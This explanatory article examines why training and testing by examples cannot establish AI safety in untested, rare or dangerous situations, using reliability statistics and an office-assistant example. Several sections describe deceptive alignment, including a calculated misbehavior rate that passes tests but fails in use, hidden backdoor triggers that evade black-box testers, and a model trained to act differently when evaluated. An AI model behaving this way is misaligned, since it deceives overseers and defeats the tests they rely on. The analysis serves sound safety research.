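# Situations training data cannot contain, and the limits of specifying AI alignment by examples

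## Teaching behavior by example, and the situations examples leave out

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend. Developers usually teach the intended behavior by example rather than writing it down as rules. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers on many example cases score well, and the model is then used on new cases. Statistics offers real assurance that this works on average, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. But the examples cannot include some of the situations that determine whether an AI system is safe. For instance, developers cannot give a model in training a genuine chance to seize control from humanity and then grade what it does. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about how much training on examples can determine a model's behavior in such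 situations.

### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a company uses a language model as an office assistant that reads its email, matches invoices to orders and can send payments from its account. The model's developers can train it to imitate demonstrations, which are records of how a good clerk dealt with past invoices. They can use ratings, where people pick the better of two draft replies and training makes replies like it more likely. Or they can use rewards, where the assistant works through a simulated month of bookkeeping and a program awards points if the accounts balance at the end. All three methods use much the same arithmetic. A number called the loss measures how badly the model did on a case, and training lowers the average loss.

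The assistant generalizes if it also does well on invoices outside the examples. A bill from a new plumber is not in its training data, but the assistant will pay it correctly if training left it with a sound rule for checking bills against orders. Many different rules give identical answers on every invoice in the training records, so the examples alone do not determine which one the assistant learns. That also depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some of the rules that fit the data rather than others. Neural networks, for instance, tend to learn simple rules.

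The training distribution covers the situations the training examples come from and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution covers the situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each one, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same distribution.

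Let ℓ(h, x) be the loss of model h on case x. If the cases are i.i.d., developers can test the finished model on fresh examples and conclude, with high confidence, that its expected loss E[ℓ(h, x)] is below some small number. This is an average-case guarantee, a bound on the expected error over a distribution, and it permits rare failures of any severity. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mishandled invoice and 0 for a correct one, and the developers establish an expected loss of at most 0.001. An assistant that misreads the due date on one invoice in a thousand meets this bound, and so does one that empties the company's account on one invoice in a thousand. A worst-case guarantee is much stronger because it ensures that no possible input leads to an unacceptable failure.

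The average-case guarantee also no longer holds when the distribution shifts, for example when the company opens a branch in Brazil and invoices arrive in Portuguese. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, called auto-induced distribution shift. An assistant rewarded for emptying the inbox quickly might answer suppliers in a way that stops them from raising disputes, and the mail it then receives would no longer resemble the mail it learned from.

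### Alignment as a problem of generalization

Alignment can look like the single problem of whether good behavior on the training examples extends to everything else. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) starts from this view, on which standard methods shape behavior fairly reliably within the training distribution and the difficulty begins outside it.

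*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. It treats pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as instances of one scheme, in which a learner reduces its expected loss with access only to i.i.d. samples. It then shows how the scheme can fail even when the learning itself goes perfectly, using the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, nobody can say exactly where in the lane a human would steer, so the model can always reduce its loss slightly by predicting routine driving better. A model that gives even odds to hitting a rare hazard and steering around it has only a slightly higher average loss, because the hazard is rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, under a logarithmic loss, even odds add about 0.69 to the loss at the hazard, compared with near-certainty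 of the right maneuver. If the hazard occurs once in 100,000 moments, this raises the average loss by 0.000007. An improvement of 0.0001 from routine driving is more than ten times as large, so the more dangerous car gets the better training score.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single average with a large collection of separate requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of cases and passing threshold. Handling hazards would be its own requirement, tested on a distribution full of hazards, so smooth lane-keeping could not make up for failing it. Developers would train on some requirements and test on others that they held back. The resulting bound gives a model that violates more than 1% of the requirements by a margin above 0.1 (on a loss scale from 0 to 1) at most a 5% chance of passing 600 randomly sampled requirements with 35 examples each.

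This works well for rare situations that developers can stage, but less well for those they can't. The procedure needs fresh examples of every requirement it tests, so someone must be able to produce them. The bounds also cover only the population of requirements that the developers sample from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen collection of requirements, and that how to build a collection that captures what people intend remains an open problem.

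Others reject the idea that the loss must capture the intention. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping a model, and that demanding a loss safe enough for a clever system to pursue directly makes the task harder than it needs to be. On this view, a model can turn out well even if the training signal is imperfect. The result depends on how training on these examples shapes the model, which is again a question about generalization.

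### The objection that the decisive cases are missing

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues against this optimism by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the color "grue" for things that are green up to some date and blue afterwards. For any condition that holds throughout training and fails in deployment, we can define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every example of safe behavior in the training data is then also an example of saferous behavior. The office assistant's records fit the rule "pay only what the company owes" and the rule "pay only what the company owes while a human reviews the payments" equally well.

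This objection is logically irrefutable, but by itself it proves little, because the same reasoning would count against every inference from past cases, including the inference that bread will still be nourishing next week. People discount such rules because they seem contrived, and a learning method with a bias toward simple rules will discount many of them too. The objection matters because training might plausibly pick up particular conditions. One is "the developers can still correct this system", which is true of every training example and affects a model's prospects.

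Behavior learned from examples can carry over badly even under ordinary conditions. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on sets of 50 demonstrations, each set showing a single trait, and measured how the models' other traits changed. Demonstrations of cooperation made all three models more compliant with harmful requests. The researchers asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to forecast such side effects, and its best forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. The training runs were small and a language model graded the answers, so the finding is more about how hard it is to predict behavior from training examples than about danger.

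*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions that developers make when they rely on such reasoning. The first is that good behavior carries over to new real-world situations. The second, which gets less attention, is that it carries over to new scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and access. An assistant trained to behave well in conversation may have seen no examples of how to act when it has a company's bank credentials.

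Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to get safe behavior on catastrophically dangerous inputs by training and testing on other, safe inputs, and if the behavior fails to carry over, they may not get to try again. He does not think this alone makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. The AI also needs to be safe only on the inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. But the comparison with Bob relies on people's extensive experience of how other people tend to turn out, and they have nothing like that experience with AI systems.

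### How a situation comes to be missing

A situation can be absent from the examples for quite different reasons, and what developers can do about it depends on the reason.

A situation may be missing from the examples because it is too rare for sampling to catch. Perhaps once in ten years, a company's supplier changes its bank details on the same day that a fraudster sends the company a forged notice of such a change. Developers who think of this case can write a hundred versions of it, so the danger lies in the rare cases that nobody thinks of. Sampling theory can tell developers how many clean tests they need to bound the frequency of those cases. Examples can also be scarce because they take too long to produce. Carlsmith mentions tasks that take many calendar months to complete, for which developers might manage a few examples but never enough to train on.

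Other inputs are impossible to construct, even if the developers know exactly what kind they want. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) points to future situations that nobody can predict in complete detail. Next year's actual correspondence, with its real names and events, is one example. The standard extreme case is the factorization of RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody has published, though any computer could check them in an instant. Collecting more data does not help in these cases. Following a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Hubinger suggests working instead with a description of the input, which he calls a pseudo-input.

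Developers could create other situations, but doing so would be too dangerous. A company can test its assistant on a sandbox account with pretend money, but it can't safely give the assistant unsupervised control of its real reserves to see whether it steals them, because the theft would ruin the company. Similarly, if an AI system had a real opportunity to disempower humanity and took it, developers might not get a second try. They can simulate these situations instead, but a simulation is useful only to the extent that the model can't tell it from reality.

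Finally, a situation may not exist yet because no system has the ability that would create it. An AI's abilities and access together determine its option set, the actions it could carry out in a given situation. Today's assistant might be unable to break into the bank's software, so no training example contains a decision about whether to do so. A more capable successor that reads the same email on the same computer has that option. Carlsmith lists an AI's improved intelligence among the conditions that developers cannot sample in advance, and he adds that fewer inputs are safe to test as abilities grow. For example, even a long conversation is a risk if the system is good enough at manipulation.

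The categories overlap. A real opportunity to take over the world, for example, is currently both too dangerous to stage and beyond any system's ability to exploit. The reason a situation is missing still matters, because collecting more data helps when the situation is rare but not when the option does not exist.

### Which failures matter

A model in an unfamiliar situation will often fail, and most of these failures are survivable. In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones, a distinction that a lot of later work relies on. In a benign failure, the system does not know how to handle something new and performs badly. It may act erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. For example, the assistant mishandles a Portuguese invoice and pays it twice. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. For example, the assistant recognizes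 that nobody is reviewing payments this week and skillfully moves money to an account it controls.

A benign failure can still do enormous damage if an incompetent system is in charge of something important. Christiano argued that such failures do not systematically favor the system's goals over human ones, and that eliminating them in every case is neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely and potentially avoidable even in the worst case. He also conceded that the distinction between benign and malign can blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person would prefer and then searches through all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is incompetence, but the search will favor strategies that exploit the error, so the outcome looks malign.

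A close counterpart in the research literature is goal misgeneralization, where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this happens in practice, both in environments they designed to produce it and in settings they did not. One proposed explanation is that flawed abilities cause failures a model can notice, while flawed goals may not. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a model with a bad habit in arithmetic will find that its bridge simulation fails and look for the mistake, but a model with a slightly wrong goal gets no such signal because it judges its results by that same goal.

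If only a few failures are intolerable, a worst-case guarantee needs to rule out only those, and average-case methods can address the rest of the model's performance. Hubinger separates the two using the notion of acceptable behavior, which he takes from Christiano. Christiano required that a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average should be good enough, and that demanding acceptable behavior in every case should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and inaction therefore count as acceptable, so the assistant may misread a bill or leave it unpaid, but it must never steal.

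The natural way to teach acceptability is to add a penalty for unacceptable behavior to the training loss. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but he notes that it guarantees acceptable behavior only on average, and only without distribution shift.

His most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. This requires a goal that reaches beyond the training period, enough understanding to see that bad behavior in training would lead to changes in that goal, and some expectation that the training pressure will eventually end. A model can also fail malignly without any of this, by learning the wrong goal and pursuing it openly from the start. But a deceptively aligned model has a reason to avoid bad behavior in exactly the situations developers can observe. A deceptively aligned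 office assistant would process every test invoice correctly, so its test results would match those of an honest one.

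## What failure-free testing proves about rare disasters

Even if a model is not deceptive, tests can only partly establish how it will behave. The limits are easiest to see under the most favorable assumption, that the office assistant's test invoices and real invoices are independent draws from the same distribution.

### What a generalization bound controls

The developers run the finished assistant on n fresh invoices and give each result a loss between 0 and 1. Call the average test loss L. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true expected loss can exceed it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

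E[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ L + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The developers choose δ, the risk of drawing a misleadingly easy set of tests. If they accept a 5% risk and run 10,000 tests, the margin on the right is about 0.012. A million tests reduce it to about 0.0012.

This version works only for fresh cases. If the developers reuse the training examples, they have to account for training having selected a rule because it fit those examples. With H candidate rules, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(H/δ). A large neural network can represent so many rules that the resulting bound is often too loose to use, which is one reason developers keep their test data separate.

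Like any average-case guarantee, this bound doesn't limit how severe a failure can be. The developers could weight failures by severity, counting a missed due date as 1 and an emptied bank account as a billion. The inequality would still hold, but its margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, so after a million tests it would be about 1.2 million instead of 0.0012. This would show only that the assistant's average harm per invoice is less than that of about 1.2 million missed due dates, which is too weak to be useful. The developers would do better to count disasters separately and bound how often they happen.

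### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the assistant does something disastrous on a random invoice. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were 3/n, this would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and if p were larger, it would be even lower. So after n tests without a disaster, the developers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

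A million clean tests therefore show that disasters happen on fewer than about three invoices in a million. To lower this bound to one in a billion, the developers would need about three billion clean tests, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

Running three billion tests is less impractical for AI models than for most machines, because developers can run a thousand copies of the assistant in parallel and finish in five weeks. But a person or program also has to check all three billion results for disasters, including subtle ones. Customers can run thousands of copies too. If the true rate is one disaster per billion invoices and those copies process a billion invoices in total, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

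### The chance of a disaster during use

Hubinger's 2019 analysis of relaxed adversarial training includes a simple model of the probability that a system that never failed in testing will behave unacceptably at least once during deployment.

Let q be the probability that the system behaves acceptably on any one case. Before testing, the model treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. A system with a given q passes n tests with probability qⁿ, so a clean record shifts belief toward values near 1. The updated probability density is (n + 1)qⁿ. To find the chance that the next m uses are all acceptable, we average qᵐ over this density:

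∫₀¹ (n + 1) qⁿ qᵐ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one unacceptable act in m uses is whatever remains, which is m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about one half over a million uses and about 99.9% over a billion. A run of n clean tests makes failure rates well above 1/n unlikely, but a million clean tests can't distinguish a rate of one in ten million from zero, while a long enough period of use can. To reduce the chance of any failure to one in a thousand, the developers need about 999 clean tests for every use, or about a trillion tests for a billion uses.

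The uniform prior implies that untested systems misbehave half the time on average, which developers might find too pessimistic. Hubinger agrees that it is conservative and hopes that unacceptable behavior is rarer in practice. A more optimistic prior lowers the final number, but developers need a reason other than the tests to adopt one.

The same model applies to a deceptively aligned system that cannot tell tests from real use. Such a system could misbehave at random, at a rate chosen to maximize its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use. If q is the probability that it behaves well in any one case, that chance is qⁿ(1 − qᵐ) for n tests and m uses. Setting the derivative to zero gives qᵐ = n/(n + m), so the probability that it misbehaves at least once in use is m/(n + m), almost the same as before. With a million tests and a billion uses, the best rate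 is about seven misdeeds per billion cases. The system would then pass all the tests with a probability of about 99.3% and misbehave at least once in use with a probability of about 99.9%.

Daniel Ziegler, who led adversarial training work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described the same strategy to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A system could fail so rarely that training would probably not reveal a failure, but wide use probably would. Hubinger adds that such a system might save its misbehavior for the inputs it considers most important. If misbehavior also does the most damage on those inputs, the outcome is worse than the formula suggests, even with no distribution shift.

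### When one failure is survivable

A disaster is less likely if it takes two failures to cause one. Under the same uniform prior, the chance of at least two failures in m uses is m(m − 1)/((n + m + 1)(n + m)), roughly the square of the chance of at least one. With a million clean tests and 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%, and the chance of at least two is about one in 10,000. In simulations, Hubinger found the same pattern for larger numbers of failures. If the chance of at least one failure is ε, the chance of a disaster that takes d failures is roughly ε to the power d.

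But squaring a probability reduces it substantially only if it is already small. After a million failure-free tests, the chance of at least two failures in a billion uses is still about 99.8%.

The risk falls much further if the failures must be consecutive. After a million tests without a failure, the chance of two failures in a row during the next million uses is about two in a million. A company could try to arrange this by having a second run of the assistant approve every payment. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and a forged letter that fools the assistant once will probably fool it again.

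### Low stakes and high stakes

In Hubinger's model, testing differs from use in that people can recover from a failure that happens in testing. If they can also recover from failures during use, most of the need for enormous test runs disappears.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano divides the whole alignment problem on this basis. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The situation stops being low-stakes if AI systems can quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

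In a low-stakes setting, average performance is enough, and even distribution shift is tolerable. If the company opens its Brazilian branch and the assistant starts mishandling invoices, the developers collect those invoices and train on them. No single error does much harm, so the total harm while the assistant adapts is small.

Christiano's formal target is that the system's total results fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T). Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions made before retraining incorporates new data, T is the total number of decisions, and the O allows for a constant factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 1, one bad payment costs at most $100, and retraining lags 50 decisions behind. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is at most $5 million, or $5 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound falls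 to 50 cents per decision. But if a single decision can destroy the company, ρ is the value of the company, and the bound on the total shortfall exceeds that value.

Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level). Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behavior from them, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

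Christiano also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a very risky situation. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, AI systems could still make things steadily worse if people did not understand the steps. Average performance is a useful target only if someone can judge it, and Christiano treats finding a good objective as the main difficulty of the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes as a separate problem. Ziegler uses the same split and points out that even a perfect training signal would not solve the problem of catastrophes.

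### Few mistakes in total, but at any time

For some learners, learning theory offers a guarantee that looks stronger than an average: a limit on the total number of mistakes over an unlimited period. Suppose the assistant has a million candidate rules for approving or rejecting invoices, one of which is correct. It follows the majority vote of the rules that have made no errors so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out. The assistant can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, even if it runs forever and an enemy picks the invoices.

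However, this does not limit when the mistakes happen. Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, points out that a learner can stay ignorant of something without harm until it first comes up, which may be at the worst possible moment. If two of the assistant's rules differ only on payments above $10 million, the assistant will find out which is right when it handles its first payment of that size.

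The theorem also counts a mistake only when the learner receives feedback showing that it was wrong. Without that feedback, the learner can repeat the same error indefinitely. If people review a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, of which only the last gets corrected. If the developers stop training and release a fixed version, the bound no longer applies.

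Christiano illustrates the problem with a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. Its trainers check the answer by splitting the range in half, asking about both halves and seeing whether the answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat, until they reach a single number and check it by hand. If the system wrongly counts 1 as prime, its answer about the whole range is wrong, but each check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of ending at 1. The system will therefore give the wrong answer thousands of times before anyone corrects it, even though it has only one fact to learn.

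He prefers designing systems that can survive a small number of errors, even if an adversary chooses the timing. He considers this more realistic than abandoning supervised learning or understanding it well enough to predict when errors will occur. This approach works for an assistant whose payments the bank can reverse, but not if the first error is irreversible.

### What engineers concluded about life-critical software

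Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades earlier. Regulators commonly require catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Even a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

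Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate this kind of reliability. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so the expected wait for the first failure on one test machine is more than a million years. With 10,000 machines, it is still 114 years.

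Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs another t hours without failing is t₀/(t + t₀). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. This formula is the continuous counterpart of Hubinger's.

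Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the most frequent bugs show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli took one experimental program, assumed that its early rate of improvement would continue, and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

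Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make the next fail too. Copies of a single AI model have even more in common than programs by separate teams, so asking several copies to approve a payment adds less safety than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

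Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing can establish the required reliability if a system rarely makes decisions in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months. This also requires checking each answer fast enough to keep up with the tests.

Highly reliable software may still be possible to build. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new system will do as well. They considered whether a strong prior could make up for limited testing, and found that the prior would have to supply almost all of the confidence. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000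 hours, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing starts.

A good record with earlier products gives only modest support for such a belief. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that even combining good test results with a good track record improved confidence only slightly.

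### How the field has responded

Later work has mostly accepted the arithmetic and looked for claims that engineers can still support. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should still measure reliability where they can, because they need the measurements to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. He shows that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it is unlikely to be practical in every case. He therefore doubts that safety standards will make it an explicit objective, and warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

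*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its most demanding level. Yet another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. For a system that runs continuously, the most demanding level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

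Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tried to make expert judgment more rigorous in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They start from the view that some uncertainty about any safety claim is inevitable. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one use in 100,000. If we know nothing about the remaining 1%, we have to allow that the system might always fail in that case. The overall chance of failure on the next use could then be slightly more than 1%, about a thousand times the limit the expert was 99% sure of. Supporting a claim of one in a billion this way would require the expert's doubt to be below one in a billion as well.

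A different response is to change the design so that it needs less evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that certain designs have a simple formula that any engineer can use to calculate the probability of failure. The best-known design pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails on one use in 10,000, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup has any fault. The chance that both fail on a given use is then at most one in 10 million, provided that doubts about the two systems are unrelated. Engineers can realistically gather enough evidence to support each of the first two figures.

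For the office assistant, the backup could be a few lines of code at the bank that refuse any payment above a fixed limit. Such a backup needs a simple test for the disaster, and the size of a payment is easy to check. Nobody has a comparably simple test for whether an email is manipulating its reader.

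## When real use differs from testing: limits on black-box evaluation

The calculations so far assumed that test invoices and real invoices come from the same distribution. In practice, developers write their tests before release, and customers then use the system in ways the tests did not cover. Statisticians can still bound the error in use, but only with information that the tests do not provide. Three preprints (papers posted without peer review) from February 2026 try to prove how much black-box testers, who judge a model only by its inputs and outputs, can miss.

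### A bound that allows for a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a system that learns from one source of data will work on another. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email and then goes to a new user. The same question arises when the office assistant, which sorts invoices into "pay" and "hold", starts work at a new branch. Leaving aside a margin for sampling error, their answer is

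error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ.

Any two rules the assistant might have learned disagree on some fraction of test invoices and some fraction of real ones. The largest difference between these fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d, where d is the divergence between the two distributions. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on test and real invoices that any single rule achieves.

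The proof compares the assistant with that best joint rule, h*. The assistant's error in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which the two disagree in use. That rate is at most ½d higher than in testing, where it is at most the assistant's test error plus the test error of h*. The two errors of h* add up to λ.

Developers can estimate d from a sample of real invoices without knowing which ones the assistant should pay, because d depends only on how often rules disagree. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell test cases from real ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger d is. But λ also depends on the correct answers in real use, which developers cannot learn from test data. If the new user wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam, no single filter suits everyone and λ is large. Developers cannot learn this from the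 earlier users' mail, or from the new user's inbox until that user starts marking messages.

For flexible models, even the part that developers can measure often makes the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose 30% of real invoices are in Portuguese and none of the test invoices are. A large neural network can represent two rules that agree on every English invoice and disagree on every Portuguese one, so ½d is at least 0.3. With a test error of 0.001, the upper bound on error in real use is therefore at least 0.301 plus λ. This is only an upper limit, so the assistant might still handle Portuguese perfectly. Showing that test results can be misleading requires a lower limit, an amount of error that no tester can avoid.

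### A trigger that random tests almost never hit

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives limits on black-box evaluation when real use differs from testing. The model in this setting switches from good to bad behavior when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger occurs with probability ε in testing and with a higher probability δ in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. For a customer in a snowy region, δ is close to 1.

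Suppose one model is safe on every input, and a second gives the same outputs except on the trigger, where it behaves badly. Let L be the difference between the second model's expected loss on triggered inputs and on ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers run m random tests on one of the models, without knowing which, and then estimate its average loss in use.

All m tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m, and in that case the testers' records look the same for both models. Yet the models' true losses in use differ by at least δL. Whatever number the testers report, it is at least δL/2 away from one of the two true values. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the testers will be on the wrong side half the time. So for at least one of the models, the expected error of their estimate is at least

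(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose that one test invoice in 100 million has an unusual numbering format. After release, a new accounting program that uses this format becomes popular, and a tenth of real invoices have it. The bad assistant pays any invoice in this format without checking it and handles everything else correctly. If we count each unchecked payment as a loss of 1, then ε is 10^-8, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. A million random tests have about a 1% chance of including the format, so (1 − ε)^m is about 0.99 and the unavoidable error is about 0.025.

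The true failure rate in this example is either zero or 10%. Developers who can't tell which can do no better than report 5%, which is off by 5 percentage points either way, so Srivastava's figure is conservative. To find the trigger with 95% probability, they would need ln(20)/ε random tests, or about 300 million.

The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the disaster rate for test invoices. But the format is ten million times as common in use as in testing, and the tests can't be used to estimate that factor.

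The theorem assumes that a single triggered case is enough for testers to identify the bad model, which favors them. But it also assumes that they see no real cases and have no idea where to look, so the result matters mainly for triggers that nobody thinks of.

It also matters less in Christiano's low-stakes case. The first 29 real invoices have about a 95% chance of including one in the new format, so if someone reviews the payments, the developers will learn about the trigger almost immediately.

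### Testers who choose their inputs

Good testers don't pick inputs at random. They study a model's answers and follow up on anything odd. Srivastava's theorem for these adaptive testers hides the trigger with a random hash function, which assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1. Inputs with a number below ε are triggers. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of any m inputs are independent, so earlier answers give no hint about which input to try next. Each new input hits the trigger with probability ε, however cleverly the testers choose it, and m inputs include a hit with probability at most mε. The testers' error is then at least

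(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This result is much weaker because ε has replaced δ. In the invoice example, the unavoidable error drops from 0.025 to about 2.5 in a billion. The hash function scatters triggers over all inputs regardless of how often each input comes up in real use, so on average triggers are as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava points this out and says this construction cannot produce a large gap between δ and ε.

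The theorem therefore shows that clever testers can miss a trigger that hardly ever comes up, but not that they can miss one that affects a tenth of real invoices. Testers who know the company's suppliers could write realistic invoices and would soon hit the more common trigger. The argument also requires real use to cover far more inputs than the testers try. If every real invoice were identical, one test would be enough.

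### A trigger that only a key holder can produce

Srivastava uses cryptography to make a trigger that is common in real use but out of reach for adaptive testers. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose each invoice has a reference number x and an approval code π, and the bad assistant misbehaves exactly when f(π) = x. If x and π are random n-bit strings, this happens with probability 2^-n. In real use, someone with the key computes the matching code for every reference number, so every real invoice is a trigger and δ is 1. Testers without the key can do only negligibly better than a coin flip at telling the bad assistant from the safe one, given any realistic amount of computing power.

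The proof requires that testers cannot compute f, even in the easy direction. Otherwise they could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. Srivastava calls this condition essential, but it is unusual, since cryptographers normally assume that everyone can compute such a function forwards. If testers cannot compute f, a simple password would hide the bad behavior about as well. For example, if the assistant misbehaves only on invoices that contain a secret 128-bit code, testers who try a billion codes a second for a century have about a one in 10^20 chance of finding it.

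Someone also has to put the codes on the real invoices. This requirement fits sabotage, where the person who planted the trigger controls some of the inputs, better than it fits a model that learned a bad goal in ordinary training.

Parts of the preprint look unfinished. One proof, about estimating risk from a model's internal computation, still contains an abandoned calculation. An extension of the adaptive theorem gives a bound of zero in the case where Srivastava says it should match the original. The bound for random tests does not depend on either result and follows from short, standard arguments. Srivastava notes that the bad models are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models may not resemble them.

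### What a perfect test record leaves open

Developers want to learn from tests both how often a model makes errors and what it is trying to do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the second as a problem of identifiability. A hidden property is identifiable if no other value of it would produce the same observations.

The paper's main theorem states that tests cannot identify a model's underlying aims if testers observe only a limited set of situations, models can respond to cues that distinguish tests from real use, and at least two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The last condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the theorem is mostly a formal version of the "saferous" argument. It does clarify one difference from Srivastava's setting, where enough random tests will eventually hit the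 trigger. If two models never differ in the situations that a test covers, repeating the test does not help.

A small simulation illustrates the theorem. Agents cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava. A bridge on the grid always has blue guardrails in testing, but only half the time in use. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, while the second takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro specified both agents in advance, so these results are not evidence about what training produces.

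In the same paper, Santos-Grueiro trained a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. On new requests, it gave the intended answer every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and answered "comply" just once. It had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the difference between a test and real use.

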